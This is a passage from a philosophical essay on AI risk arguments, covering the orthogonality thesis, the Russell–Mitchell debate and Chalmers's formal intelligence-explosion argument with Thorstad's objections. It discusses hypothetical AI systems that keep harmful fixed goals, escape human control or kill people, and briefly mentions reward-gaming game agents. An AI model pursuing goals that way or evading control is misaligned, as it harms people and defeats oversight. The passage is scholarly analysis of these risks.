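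An AI can sometimes serve its final goal by giving it up. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, devoted to ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser and demands that it adopt a new goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. If it accepts, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain. The maximiser accepts for the sake of paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, present further cases and use them to separate two readings of the thesis. The strong reading holds that nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any final goal in *every* environment, while the weak reading holds that each such pair is compatible in *some* environment. The cases refute only the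 strong reading.

Häggström answers the list of fourteen thoughts by distinguishing two senses of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a system if the system can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also conclude that it is true. All fourteen are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because they are accessible to us. They may not all be strongly accessible, because greater intelligence makes it harder to believe falsehoods. A very intelligent system is less able than a fool to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström says that for a system that cares only about Go, "negative utility" would mean "fewer wins at Go". In that sense, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false.

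This last move is a little quick, because Müller and Cannon explained in the online exchange that they meant utility in Jeremy Bentham's sense, pleasure minus pain, rather than the Go program's own utility. Häggström answers that version too. He grants that the program could work out that killing everyone reduces the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, but he expects it to react with something like "Yes, but so what". The program could therefore have the thoughts in the second group, and even accept them, without being motivated by them.

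He also suggests that our flexibility about goals may be a sign of confusion. People try out one aim after another because they cannot see clearly what they ultimately want, while the paperclip maximiser knows exactly. The closest human parallel he finds to such a rigid goal is that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next shot. Müller and Cannon might reasonably count this example in their favour, because many addicts, when they think about it, wish they did not want heroin.

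Still, they have no rival account of how a mind would evaluate its most basic goals. In the exchange with readers, they acknowledged that they had no theory of goals and that an agent might need one or more fixed goals to judge anything at all. The second point is close to Häggström's premise.

### Would moral truth move a machine?

Häggström identifies a weak point in his own reply. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal by some more fundamental standard, and switch to it. Häggström answered that a system that switched would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". This assumes that a system can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending, and he concedes that there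 is "a bit of circularity" in his answer.

He says the assumption would fail if three philosophical claims were all true. Moral realism holds that there is an objectively true morality. Moral cognitivism, as he uses the term, holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn what that morality is. Moral internalism holds that any such agent that learned it would be compelled to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it holds, the maximiser would probably abandon paperclips, unless a world full of them happened to be morally ideal. He doubts the combination but gives it some probability, so he concludes that it lowers the risk of catastrophe but not to zero. He warns readers not to take "nonzero" to mean tiny, and puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe within a century at about 10%.

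Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Opinion on internalism was more evenly split, with 41% for it and 45% against. He argues that even a strong form of internalism would not protect us. Internalists accept that some people can discuss ethics brilliantly and remain unmoved, but say that these people are not making *sincere* moral judgments. Internalism therefore allows for a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then kills everyone. It implies only that the declaration was insincere. Häggström's third claim is stronger, since he stipulates that knowledge of morality compels action. That version would protect us, but someone who accepts ordinary internalism has not accepted it.

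Müller and Cannon had considered and rejected two replies of this kind. The first is relativism. If every goal is as good as every other, a superintelligence has nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals, and the orthogonality thesis holds even for general intelligence. They object that nobody who makes the standard argument has stated or defended this assumption, and that it would reduce a warning of "risk" to a report of the speaker's own ethics. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical of moral realism and still debates ethics almost every day. The argument from goal integrity does not depend on relativism, because a system that judges goals by how many paperclips they yield would keep its goal even if that goal were objectively wrong.

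The second reply is that a superintelligence might have moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon ask whether this is possible, whether an AI with no motivation at all is possible, and whether such an AI would be dangerous. Only the first question is relevant to the paperclip maximiser, which is intensely motivated. Müller and Cannon also say that this reply makes the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. On Dung's interpretation, however, the reply is nearly the same claim as the thesis.

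### Russell and Mitchell on whether a machine would know what we mean

A public dispute between two computer scientists also depends on what "intelligence" means. Stuart Russell has argued that if we give the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than we are, we lose. In his example, people tell a superintelligent climate control system to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and it decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, replied that this machine is supposed to exceed us in general wisdom and social skills, yet it lacks common sense. She believes that general intelligence includes common sense, values and social judgment, so no machine could be generally intelligent without them.

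Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated the motion that the quest for true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our time" on a podcast in February 2021 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). According to the Computing Community Consortium's summary, Russell compared AI with a fixed objective to King Midas. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's commentary, Mitchell said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to do some simple task would lack something that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman. The listener concluded that by "intelligence" Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly in the service of many goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly and helpful.

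If so, the two were talking past one another, and neither necessarily equivocated. But the diagnosis is unfair to Mitchell, who makes two separate claims. One is that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by their instructions. This is very plausible but not very reassuring. One commenter on the listener's piece noted that people sometimes realise their parents wanted them to have different desires, yet keep the ones they have. Similarly, a climate machine could understand that its designers did not want to die, but if its goal concerns only carbon dioxide, that knowledge gives it no reason to spare them.

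The other claim is that human intelligence cannot be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that a machine's goals will likewise have to grow along with its intelligence. Mitchell admits that she cannot prove that general intelligence needs our apparent shortcomings. In a Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she writes that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of an intelligence that has no goals until humans insert them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Unlike the first claim, this one contradicts the orthogonality thesis. It still leaves open whose good the values serve, since an organism's need to survive and flourish is not a concern for anyone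 else.

Dung offers some evidence on the other side from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. Designers can train a system on almost any reward, however silly. For example, some programs that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles for ever, which takes skill but is pointless. He cautions that it is an open question whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems from any reward at all, and that this evidence may not apply to other kinds of training.

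### Two senses, or one sense and a disputed premise?

In the exchange with readers, Müller and Cannon put the argument for existential risk more formally. The first premise is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, there is an existential risk. The second premise is that there is such a prospect, and the conclusion is that there is an existential risk. Müller and Cannon doubted the second premise because they were unsure whether one system could meet both conditions. In this form the argument is valid, because "superintelligent" applies to one system throughout, and the critics are now disputing a premise.

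This seems to be the right way to see the disagreement, but the charge of equivocation still has some merit. Stoneham's test is to ask why the arguer believes each premise. She may accept the orthogonality thesis only because Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding means, which can serve any end. That reason doesn't cover a system that also surpasses us at working out which ends are worth having. If she applies the thesis to such a system, she equivocates, and Müller and Cannon's objection holds against her. But she may instead accept the thesis because an agent judges any proposed change of goals by the goals it already has. That reason also applies to general intelligence, so the argument needs only one sense of the word. Häggström calls that sense instrumental, but he could as easily call it general, since he credits his superintelligence with every cognitive ability that humans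 have.

Whether a highly intelligent system would keep its final goal is still disputed. Häggström's reasoning is strongest for a system with a single, explicit goal. It is weaker for a system with vague or conflicting goals like ours, because such a system may have no settled standard for rejecting a change to them.

The two sides may also be shifting the sense of "can". Bostrom's thesis concerns only what is *possible*, but *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* observes that one statement of it reads more naturally as the far stronger claim that high intelligence is about equally *likely* to go with any set of motivations. If Müller and Cannon's other premise is true, the weaker claim implies that there is some risk, but not how large it is. Müller and Cannon also overstate that other premise. One reader objected that most people who worry about AI think a superintelligence *could* escape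 human control, and few think it certainly would. They replied that they had meant "definitely", and that the argument would have a different structure without it.

Suppose that superintelligent systems do revise their goals. Müller and Cannon told readers they assumed the results of such reflection would not be random. Another reader replied that reflection could reliably lead to values that are terrible for us. Häggström, developing a suggestion by the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a system's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. There may also be a moderate number of such places, some good for humans and some not, and designers would then have to make sure that a system starts close enough to a good one to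 end up there.

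## The argument restated without the word "intelligence"

### Banning a word

A simple way to check whether an argument slides between two senses of a word is to restate it without the word. In *Taboo Your Words*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) takes this test from a party game in which a player has to get a partner to guess "baseball" without saying "bat", "hit" or "pitch". In his example, Albert claims that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry claims that it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert has to say that the tree causes vibrations in the air, and Barry that it causes no auditory experiences. They turn out to agree about everything that happens in the forest. The test can also expose a disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would predict artificial intelligence within thirty years, but that they might find they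 expected quite different things if they had to describe them without words like "computers" or "think".

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers develops a more careful version, which he calls the method of elimination. Two people give up the word they are arguing over, then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that would help settle the original question. If they find one, their disagreement is real, and if they don't, it was probably about the word. For questions of the form "What is X?" he adds subscripts. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and ask what each is good for. If they agree on that, they disagree only about which one to call "freedom".

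The method is also useful when only one person is talking. Chalmers suggests asking a philosopher who thinks that free will is compatible with determinism to state the view without using "free will". It is just as easy to ask the same of someone who offers an argument. Take the bats with handles. Without the word "bats", the premises are that certain flying animals are mammals and that certain wooden clubs have handles, and nobody would now conclude that some mammals have handles. A careless version of the explosion argument does better than this, but it has gaps too. Without "intelligence", it might go:

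1. People will build machines that outdo them at many mental tasks.
2. A machine that outdoes its makers at designing AI can design one that outdoes it at designing AI.
3. So there will be machines that far outdo people at science, strategy and whatever else people care about.

Line 1 doesn't imply that the machines will be better than us at designing AI, and line 2 doesn't imply that brilliant designers of AI will be brilliant at anything else. Both gaps were easy to miss when every line used the phrase "more intelligent". To fill them, the argument must state the missing connections as premises.

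Some words can't be replaced. Two people who disagree about whether mice are conscious may find that, without "conscious", "experience" and every near-synonym, they can no longer say what they disagree about, although the disagreement is real. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion and thinks it happens only with a few very basic concepts, such as those behind "ought" and "exists". If the concept of intelligence were one of them, we couldn't state the explosion argument without the word, and we would learn nothing about equivocation by trying. Chalmers's own restatement of the argument is good evidence that intelligence isn't one of these concepts.

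### Two jobs for "intelligence"

Chalmers restates the argument in a section of *The Singularity* titled "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He was responding to people who doubt that intelligence exists, or that the notion carries over from humans to machines, not to a charge of equivocation. He suggests talking instead about cognitive capacities, meaning specific abilities, such as programming, in which we can compare systems.

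The restatement shows that "intelligence" had referred both to what each generation had more of and used to build the next, and to what made the outcome matter. People care about an intelligence explosion because of what the resulting systems could do, such as advance science, make weapons, take over the world or bring peace. Chalmers points out that many or most of the capacities we care about do not amplify themselves. Happiness is the clearest case, since being happy doesn't obviously make anyone better at creating happier beings. So we should expect such a capacity to explode only if it rises along with another that does amplify itself.

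Chalmers uses G for the capacity that drives the series and H for a capacity that we care about. G might be programming ability and H some particular reasoning ability. This fits his later advice in *Verbal Disputes* to stop asking what X is and instead ask which roles we want X to play and what can play them. He adds that one thing will rarely be best at all the roles. The original explosion argument in effect assumed otherwise, since it used intelligence as both G and H.

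### The definitions

A *parameter* is a function G that assigns a positive number G(a) to every cognitive system a. It *measures* a capacity if G(a) > G(b) exactly when a has more of the capacity than b. Chalmers remarks that one might also want the sizes of the numbers to mean something, so that a score of 200 is in some sense twice as good as 100. He doesn't insist on this, but the next definition uses ratios, so whether a parameter satisfies that definition can depend on the scale.

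G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever one system has more G than another, it has more H by at least the same factor:

if G(a) > G(b), then H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

So if one system programs 1.1 times as well as another, it must reason at least 1.1 times as well. *Loose tracking* demands much less. G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H you care to name, some level of G guarantees it:

for every y there is an x such that, if G(a) > x, then H(a) > y.

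H can lag far behind G and still satisfy this, and can even fall from one system to the next. Suppose reasoning rises only as the two-thirds power of programming. Then a system that programs 1,000 times as well as we do reasons 100 times as well, because 1,000<sup>2/3</sup> is 100. Programming then tracks reasoning loosely but not strictly, since a high enough programming score yields any given reasoning score.

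Chalmers also explains loose tracking informally, as the requirement that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H. Read literally, that is weaker than his definition, and the proof needs the definition. Suppose a system's reasoning score is 200 − 10,000/G, where G is its programming score. A system that scores 100 for programming scores 100 for reasoning, and any increase in its programming score raises its reasoning score a little, but the reasoning score never reaches 200. This case fits the informal explanation but fails the definition. Chalmers also includes the word "nonvacuously" in the definition. Without it, if no system could score above 500 for programming, "every system that scores above 500 for programming has superhuman reasoning" would count as true because there are no such systems.

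Either kind of tracking can hold within a limited class of systems, which he calls φ. For example, G might track H among systems with one architecture but not among others.

The definition of G′ does the most to separate the senses of "intelligence". G′(a) is the highest value of G that a system a can give to a system it creates. If G is programming ability, a software company's G′ is the programming score of the best coding system it could build. H′ is defined the same way for H. I'll call G′ and H′ *creation capacities*.

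Next, a system is *downstream* from x if x created it, or created something that created it, and so on, with G rising at every step. G is *self-amplifying* relative to x if both of these hold:

- x can create something with more G than x has, or in symbols, G′(x) > G(x);
- G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from x.

The claim that G strictly tracks G′ is the proportionality thesis stated without the word "intelligence". G++ and H++ systems are systems with G and H, respectively, far above the human level.

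### The proof

The argument now has only two premises.

1. G is self-amplifying relative to us.
2. G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from us.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be systems with G++ and H++.

Premise 2 is the *correlation premise*. Chalmers proves the conclusion in a short paragraph, which I'll take more slowly. Let AI₀ be us.

(a) By premise 1, we can create a system, AI₁, with more G than we have. Let δ be G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), the ratio of its G to ours, which is greater than 1.

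(b) AI₁ has δ times as much G as we have. By strict tracking, it has at least δ times as much G′, so G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).

(c) We were able to create AI₁, so the best system we can create is at least as good as AI₁. That is, G′(AI₀) ≥ G(AI₁).

(d) From (b) and (c), G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁). So AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, with at least δ times as much G as AI₁ has.

(e) AI₂ is at least δ times as good as AI₁, just as AI₁ was δ times as good as us, so steps (b) to (d) apply again with each label moved up by one. In general, AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ with at least δ times its own G.

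(f) Absent defeaters, every system creates what it can. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times what it is in us. Because δ is greater than 1, G eventually exceeds any threshold we choose for G++.

(g) Take any level of H, such as the threshold for H++. By the correlation premise, some level of G guarantees that level of H. By (f), some system in the series exceeds that level of G, so that system has H++.

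Chalmers doesn't state step (c), but he needs it to get from (b) to (d). Only the last step depends on the correlation premise, so you can reject that premise and still accept that G will explode.

Suppose G is programming ability. On an invented scale, we score 100 and the best programmer we can build, AI₁, scores 110, so δ is 1.1. Our creation capacity is 110. AI₁ programs 1.1 times as well as we do, so its creation capacity is at least 1.1 × 110, or 121. It builds AI₂, which scores 121 and can build a system that scores at least 133.1. At this minimum rate, the score is about 97 times ours after 48 generations and about 107 times ours after 49, so if G++ means a 100-fold rise, the 49th generation reaches it.

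Now let H be a reasoning ability that rises as the two-thirds power of programming, as before. Reasoning then improves by only about 6.6% per generation. A 100-fold rise in reasoning requires a 1,000-fold rise in programming, so we have to wait until the 73rd generation for H++. The number of generations depends heavily on δ:

| Each generation's G, compared with the last | Generations to a 100-fold rise | Generations to a 1,000-fold rise |
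|---|---|---|
| 1.01 times | 463 | 695 |
| 1.1 times | 49 | 73 |
| 2 times | 7 | 10 |

Chalmers stipulated in the original argument that each system in the series was ahead of its creator by at least δ, but here he proves it. Suppose the gains shrank, so that a system 10% better than us could build one only 5% better than itself, which could build one 2.5% better, and so on. The programming scores would go 100, 110, 115.5, 118.4 and level off at about 121. Strict tracking rules this out at the first step, because AI₁ is 1.1 times as good as we are but its creation capacity would be only 1.05 times ours (115.5 against 110). So someone who expects diminishing returns denies premise 1, and can say exactly where it fails.

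The proof doesn't establish when any of this will happen. *The Singularity* had separately argued that the later steps would be quick, because the new systems would run on much faster hardware than brains, but the word "soon" doesn't appear in the restated conclusion. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a quantity that grows from generation to generation can become infinite by a finite date only if its gains add up to infinity and the lengths of the generations add up to a finite time. No growth rate per generation is enough if every generation takes as long as the last. Chalmers needs only a finite rise, but how soon it happens also depends on the length of the generations. If each generation takes two years, 49 generations take 98 years, and 73 take 146. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into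 four years.

### What the proof takes for granted

One easily overlooked assumption in the proof is that "us" refers to a single cognitive system with a single score. That system must also be the one that builds AI₁. We can't use the average programmer when we measure G and the whole AI industry when we measure G′. If the industry builds AI₁, then AI₁ has to program better than the industry. This closes the gap left by Good's comparison with individuals, but it may put the start of the series later than people expect.

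The argument also assumes that we count as downstream from ourselves. Step (b) uses strict tracking to compare AI₁ with us, but the definition covers only systems downstream from us, and we didn't create ourselves. If we read the definition strictly, premise 1 implies nothing about how the creation capacity of AI₁ compares with ours. AI₁ could then be a better programmer than we are but unable to build anything better than itself. Counting every system as trivially downstream from itself fixes this, and Chalmers presumably meant it that way.

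The definition of G′ also assumes that there is a *highest* level of G that a system can give to its creations. There might not be one. Perhaps a lab could build a system with any programming score below 110, but not one that scores exactly 110. We can repair the definition by letting G′ be the smallest number that the lab's creations can't exceed, which is 110 here. The proof still works as long as each system in the series falls slightly short of its creator's limit. Suppose the lab builds a system that scores 109, so that δ is 1.09. The limit for that system is then at least 1.09 × 110, or 119.9, which is more than 1.09 × 109, or about 118.8. So it can build something at least 1.09 times as good as itself, with a little room to spare, and the same is true at every later step. (If there is no limit at all to what some system can create, G′ has no value for it, but then it could create a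 G++ system straight away.)

None of these points is a serious objection, since each is easy to fix. But they show that the claim "the conclusion follows" applies to one exact reading of the premises.

### Weaker premises that still do the job

Premises about *all* systems downstream from us are very strong. Chalmers lists several ways to ask for less.

The tracking only needs to hold within one class of systems, perhaps one family of architectures, provided that systems in this class can create others in the same class. Programming ability and the ability to create programmers need not go together in other kinds of machine. If we are not in the class ourselves, strict tracking doesn't compare us with AI₁, so the series has to start from the first system in the class, and we have to assume separately that this system can create a better one of its own kind. The proof then goes through as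 before.

The proof uses strict tracking only to compare each system with its immediate creator, so the tracking has to hold only along one line of descent.

We can also replace H with H′, the ability to create systems with H. A superb designer of AI might be a bad poet, yet be able to build a system that writes good poems. Chalmers uses happiness as his example. It isn't very plausible that better designers are happier, but it is somewhat more plausible that they are better able to create happy systems. So happiness could explode along with design ability, either in the main series or in side branches. With this weaker premise, the argument also requires the designers to choose to build happy systems. In the original version, each system in the series would have H whether or not its creator cared about H.

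Chalmers also allows G and H to amplify each other, so that high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. He gives no example, but suppose that building good AI takes both programming and the ability to design experiments. Suppose also that a system with scores G and H can create one that scores 1.1 × √(G × H) on each. We score 100 on both, so we can create a system that scores 110 on both, which can create one that scores 121 on both, and so on indefinitely. But neither capacity is self-amplifying alone. For example, a system that scores 110 for programming and 100 for experiments could create a successor that scores only about 115 for programming, although strict tracking would require 121. Someone looking for a single capacity that drives the explosion would therefore wrongly conclude that no explosion could happen.

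Finally, strict tracking does not have to continue for ever. If G++ means a 100-fold rise and δ is 1.1, then 49 generations are enough, and strict tracking can break down in the 50th without affecting the conclusion about G. For H++, strict tracking has to last until G is high enough to guarantee H++, which took 73 generations in the example. This weakening is important because the laws of physics presumably limit every capacity, which would make a premise about arbitrarily high levels of G false. The correlation premise should likewise require only that some reachable level of G guarantees H++, rather than that every level of H has a level of G that guarantees it.

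### Where the ambiguity has gone

Each letter in the restated argument stands for a single function from systems to numbers, and it keeps that meaning throughout. G is the same function in premises 1 and 2, and H is the same function in premise 2 and the conclusion. The argument therefore doesn't equivocate, and the proof shows that it is valid.

The things that "intelligence" ran together are still there, but they now have different names. Each of the shifts that critics found in the explosion argument has turned into a claim that somebody can deny:

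| What "intelligence" ran together | New names | What a critic can deny |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at a task, and skill at raising that skill | G and G′ | G strictly tracks G′ |
| Skill at designing AI, and broad ability | G and H | G loosely tracks H |
| Intelligent behaviour, and real understanding | Two choices of H | G loosely tracks H when H is understanding |

In the new notation, Toby Walsh's complaint about meta-intelligence is that believers in the explosion confuse G with G′. According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, Walsh's example was Chalmers's remark about extending machine learning by improving the learning algorithm. The example is a poor one, because humans improve the algorithm there, not the AI. But the charge itself is reasonable, and Yampolskiy answers it by pointing out that Chalmers explicitly says his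 proof assumes the proportionality thesis. The restated argument makes this answer much clearer. G and G′ are different functions with different values (we scored 100 on one and 110 on the other), and premise 1 includes the claim that G′ keeps pace with G. Walsh can still reject that claim, but he can't say that anyone has confused the two functions.

Chalmers summarizes the result as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Manifestation means that systems actually use their capacities, the condition expressed by the phrase "absent defeaters". He wants opponents to say which of the three they expect to fail. A critic who used to object that "intelligence" is ambiguous now also has to say which one fails, and for which capacities.

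The restated argument can still equivocate. "G" is a placeholder, not the kind of substitute word that Yudkowsky warns against when people ban a word. The argument is valid whatever we put in place of G, but it isn't about anything until we choose something, and the words we choose can be ambiguous too. Suppose someone chooses programming ability. She supports premise 1 by pointing out that good machine learning engineers build good coding systems, and she supports the correlation premise by pointing out that people who are quick at programming puzzles tend to be good at logic. Her evidence supports premises about two different skills, so by Stoneham's standard she is equivocating, even though her argument is valid. The restatement lets us catch this by asking her which function G is and checking whether both pieces of evidence are about that function.

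Suppose she passes the check and programming ability does explode, while political judgment stays roughly at the human level because no amount of skill with code makes up for a lack of experience with people. One person could call this an intelligence explosion and another could deny it, and both would have a point. Without the word "intelligence", we can say that programming ability amplified itself but didn't loosely track political judgment, so the correlation premise was false for that choice of H. It might still be true for mathematical reasoning. The correlation premise is a family of premises, one for each capacity we might care about, and Chalmers finds it more plausible at first sight for doing science than for being happy.

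## Whether a cognitive capacity can amplify itself

In the restated argument, the explosion depends entirely on the first premise, that some capacity G is self-amplifying relative to us. The proof assumes this premise, so anyone defending the conclusion needs evidence that such a capacity exists.

### Three ways the series could stop

Chalmers lists three *structural obstacles*, reasons why there might be no interesting capacity that amplifies itself. We may already be near the upper limit of what is possible. Higher levels may be possible but beyond our reach, which he calls failure of takeoff. We may be able to build systems better than ourselves, but each generation may improve on the last by less.

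Chalmers doubts that a limit is close. Physics and the theory of computation may set a ceiling, but it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to arrive just below it. On takeoff, he argues that we can probably emulate a brain and then improve the emulation. His argument depends mostly on the second step, since he concedes elsewhere in the paper that making an emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. A related worry is that designers who improve a system in small steps could get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse. Chalmers answers that a design can be varied in so many ways that some path upward is likely, and that designers can also jump to a promising design that differs by more than a small change.

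He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of the three. If each gain is half the one before, as in his example of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the total levels off about 21% above the start. If the *n*th gain is instead 10% divided by *n* (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the total grows without limit, but a 100-fold rise takes about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> generations. So the argument can fail even if there is no ceiling, because growth may be too slow.

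Chalmers answered McDermott's version of this objection by pointing out that δ is a fixed minimum. This keeps the argument valid, but he acknowledges that it leaves open whether any real series of systems has such a minimum. McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a single method only has to extend far enough to get from AI to AI+, because more intelligent systems will keep finding new and better methods. That expectation is close to the proportionality thesis itself, so it can't be evidence for the thesis.

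Chalmers calls it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators focused on this thesis. His wording of it varies, and in the reply an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the systems designed. If δ is a fixed number of points, the scores might run 100, 110, 120, 130. The percentage gains shrink, so strict tracking fails, but the series still reaches 10,000 after 990 generations. The restated argument's premise is therefore stronger than its conclusion requires, unless the conclusion includes "soon".

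Chalmers's two doubts about the superteacher parody are, in effect, that the improvement may never take off and that its returns may diminish. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so if AI design escapes these obstacles, it must be because of some fact about AI design. One candidate is that a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has, while an AI designer can change the architecture, add memory or run the system faster. This is a good reason to think that AI has more room for improvement than teaching, but it doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one proportionately easier.

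### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Strict tracking compares ratios, so whether it holds depends on the numbers we assign to each capacity. Chalmers does not draw out this consequence of his definitions. Suppose that G measures programming ability, that humans score 100, and that every system can build one whose score is halfway between the builder's score and 200. Suppose also that we rescale G as F = 10,000/(200 − G), and that H is a reasoning ability whose score is always a tenth of G.

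| System | G | F | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Us | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| AI₁ | 150 | 200 | 15 |
| AI₂ | 175 | 400 | 17.5 |
| AI₃ | 187.5 | 800 | 18.75 |
| Ceiling | 200 | none | 20 |

G is not self-amplifying. AI₁ has 1.5 times as much G as we have, but the best system it can build scores 175, only 1.17 times the 150 scored by the best system we can build. F ranks the systems in the same order as G, so by Chalmers's definition it measures the same capacity. But each system can build one with exactly twice its own F, so F is self-amplifying and rises without limit, even though the systems and what they can do are the same in both columns.

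F fails the correlation premise. No level of F, however high, guarantees an H above 20, so F doesn't loosely track H. But someone could try to save the argument by rescaling H as well. The quantity 1,000/(20 − H) equals F at every step, so F tracks it perfectly, and both premises are true. The conclusion is then that two numbers will grow forever, which is compatible with programs that hardly improve after the third generation.

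A bounded series could still be dangerous. If a system with a G of 180 could already do everything we mean by "superintelligent", AI₃ would be superintelligent even though G could never exceed 200. The danger depends on what systems at each level can do, which we can't infer from the growth rate of an arbitrary score.

Chalmers warned about the opposite case, in which rescaling to a logarithmic measure makes the argument fail. If scores rise by 10% a generation, from 100 to 110 to 121, their base-10 logarithms are 2, 2.041 and 2.083, which rise by the same amount each time and so by a shrinking percentage. He asks for measures that fit our intuitions, and says that if superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, the measure must be one on which 100 times is enough to count as superintelligence. His formal definition doesn't require the sizes of the numbers to mean something, but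 the example with F suggests that the argument needs them to.

Intuition doesn't help much in meeting it, because few people have a view on whether one programmer is 1.1 or 1.2 times as good as another. It is better to measure something with its own units, such as the amount of computation needed to do a fixed task.

### The case for and against proportionate gains

Chalmers offers some evidence for proportionality. He says that relatively small differences in design ability among humans seem to lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

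Thorstad makes two objections to this. First, the example covers only one moment in the history of computing, so it can't show that high returns continue. That moment also came at the very beginning, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Second, Chalmers "equivocates between intelligence and design capacities". The example is about Turing's ability as a designer, but the thesis it is meant to support is about intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

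Chalmers could avoid the equivocation by talking about design ability throughout, an option Thorstad considers. The example would then have to show that a small difference in design ability between two people led to a large difference in the design ability of what they built. Thorstad rightly points out that it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the difference between Turing and an average person was small. In the notation of the restated argument, the example compares two people's creation capacities without specifying how much G either had or could give to a machine.

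His positive case against the explosion begins by placing the burden of proof on its advocates. They expect intelligence to grow exponentially or faster through several orders of magnitude, and such claims need strong evidence because rapid growth often ends. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from that period predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

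He then gives four reasons to expect AI progress to slow down. One is that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Another is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a program's work, the program gets at most ten times faster, however much they speed up that part. A third is that physical constraints, such as heat and the size of atoms, already make it hard to shrink transistors further.

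The remaining reason is that performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Thorstad argues that anyone who says computers became 33 million times more intelligent must explain what "intelligence" means here and why such a large increase hasn't brought the expected powers.

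That is a fair challenge, but whether improvement is linear depends on the scale. Elo ratings, the standard for chess and Go players, are logarithmic, so a fixed gap in rating corresponds to fixed odds of winning. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating the original program multiply by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose measures that show exponential growth, and the odds of winning are one such measure, though nobody has shown that they are a better guide to design ability than ratings are.

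His point about ideas does not depend on a score for intelligence, because it concerns how much research it takes to make a fixed amount of progress. I think it is his most important objection. But it shows only that each improvement takes more research than the last. In an intelligence explosion the supply of research also grows, because the improved systems do the research, so the outcome depends on whether that supply grows faster than the amount of research each improvement requires.

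### Effort against difficulty

According to Bostrom, the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals *optimization power*, the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, divided by *recalcitrance*, the system's resistance to improvement. Yudkowsky has asked a similar question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is how much more thinking a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve its own thinking.

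Suppose that optimization power is proportional to the system's own intelligence, I, because the system does the work. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance:

| Recalcitrance | Rate of increase in I | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Proportional to I | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | Linear |
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | Proportional to I² | Infinite in a finite time |

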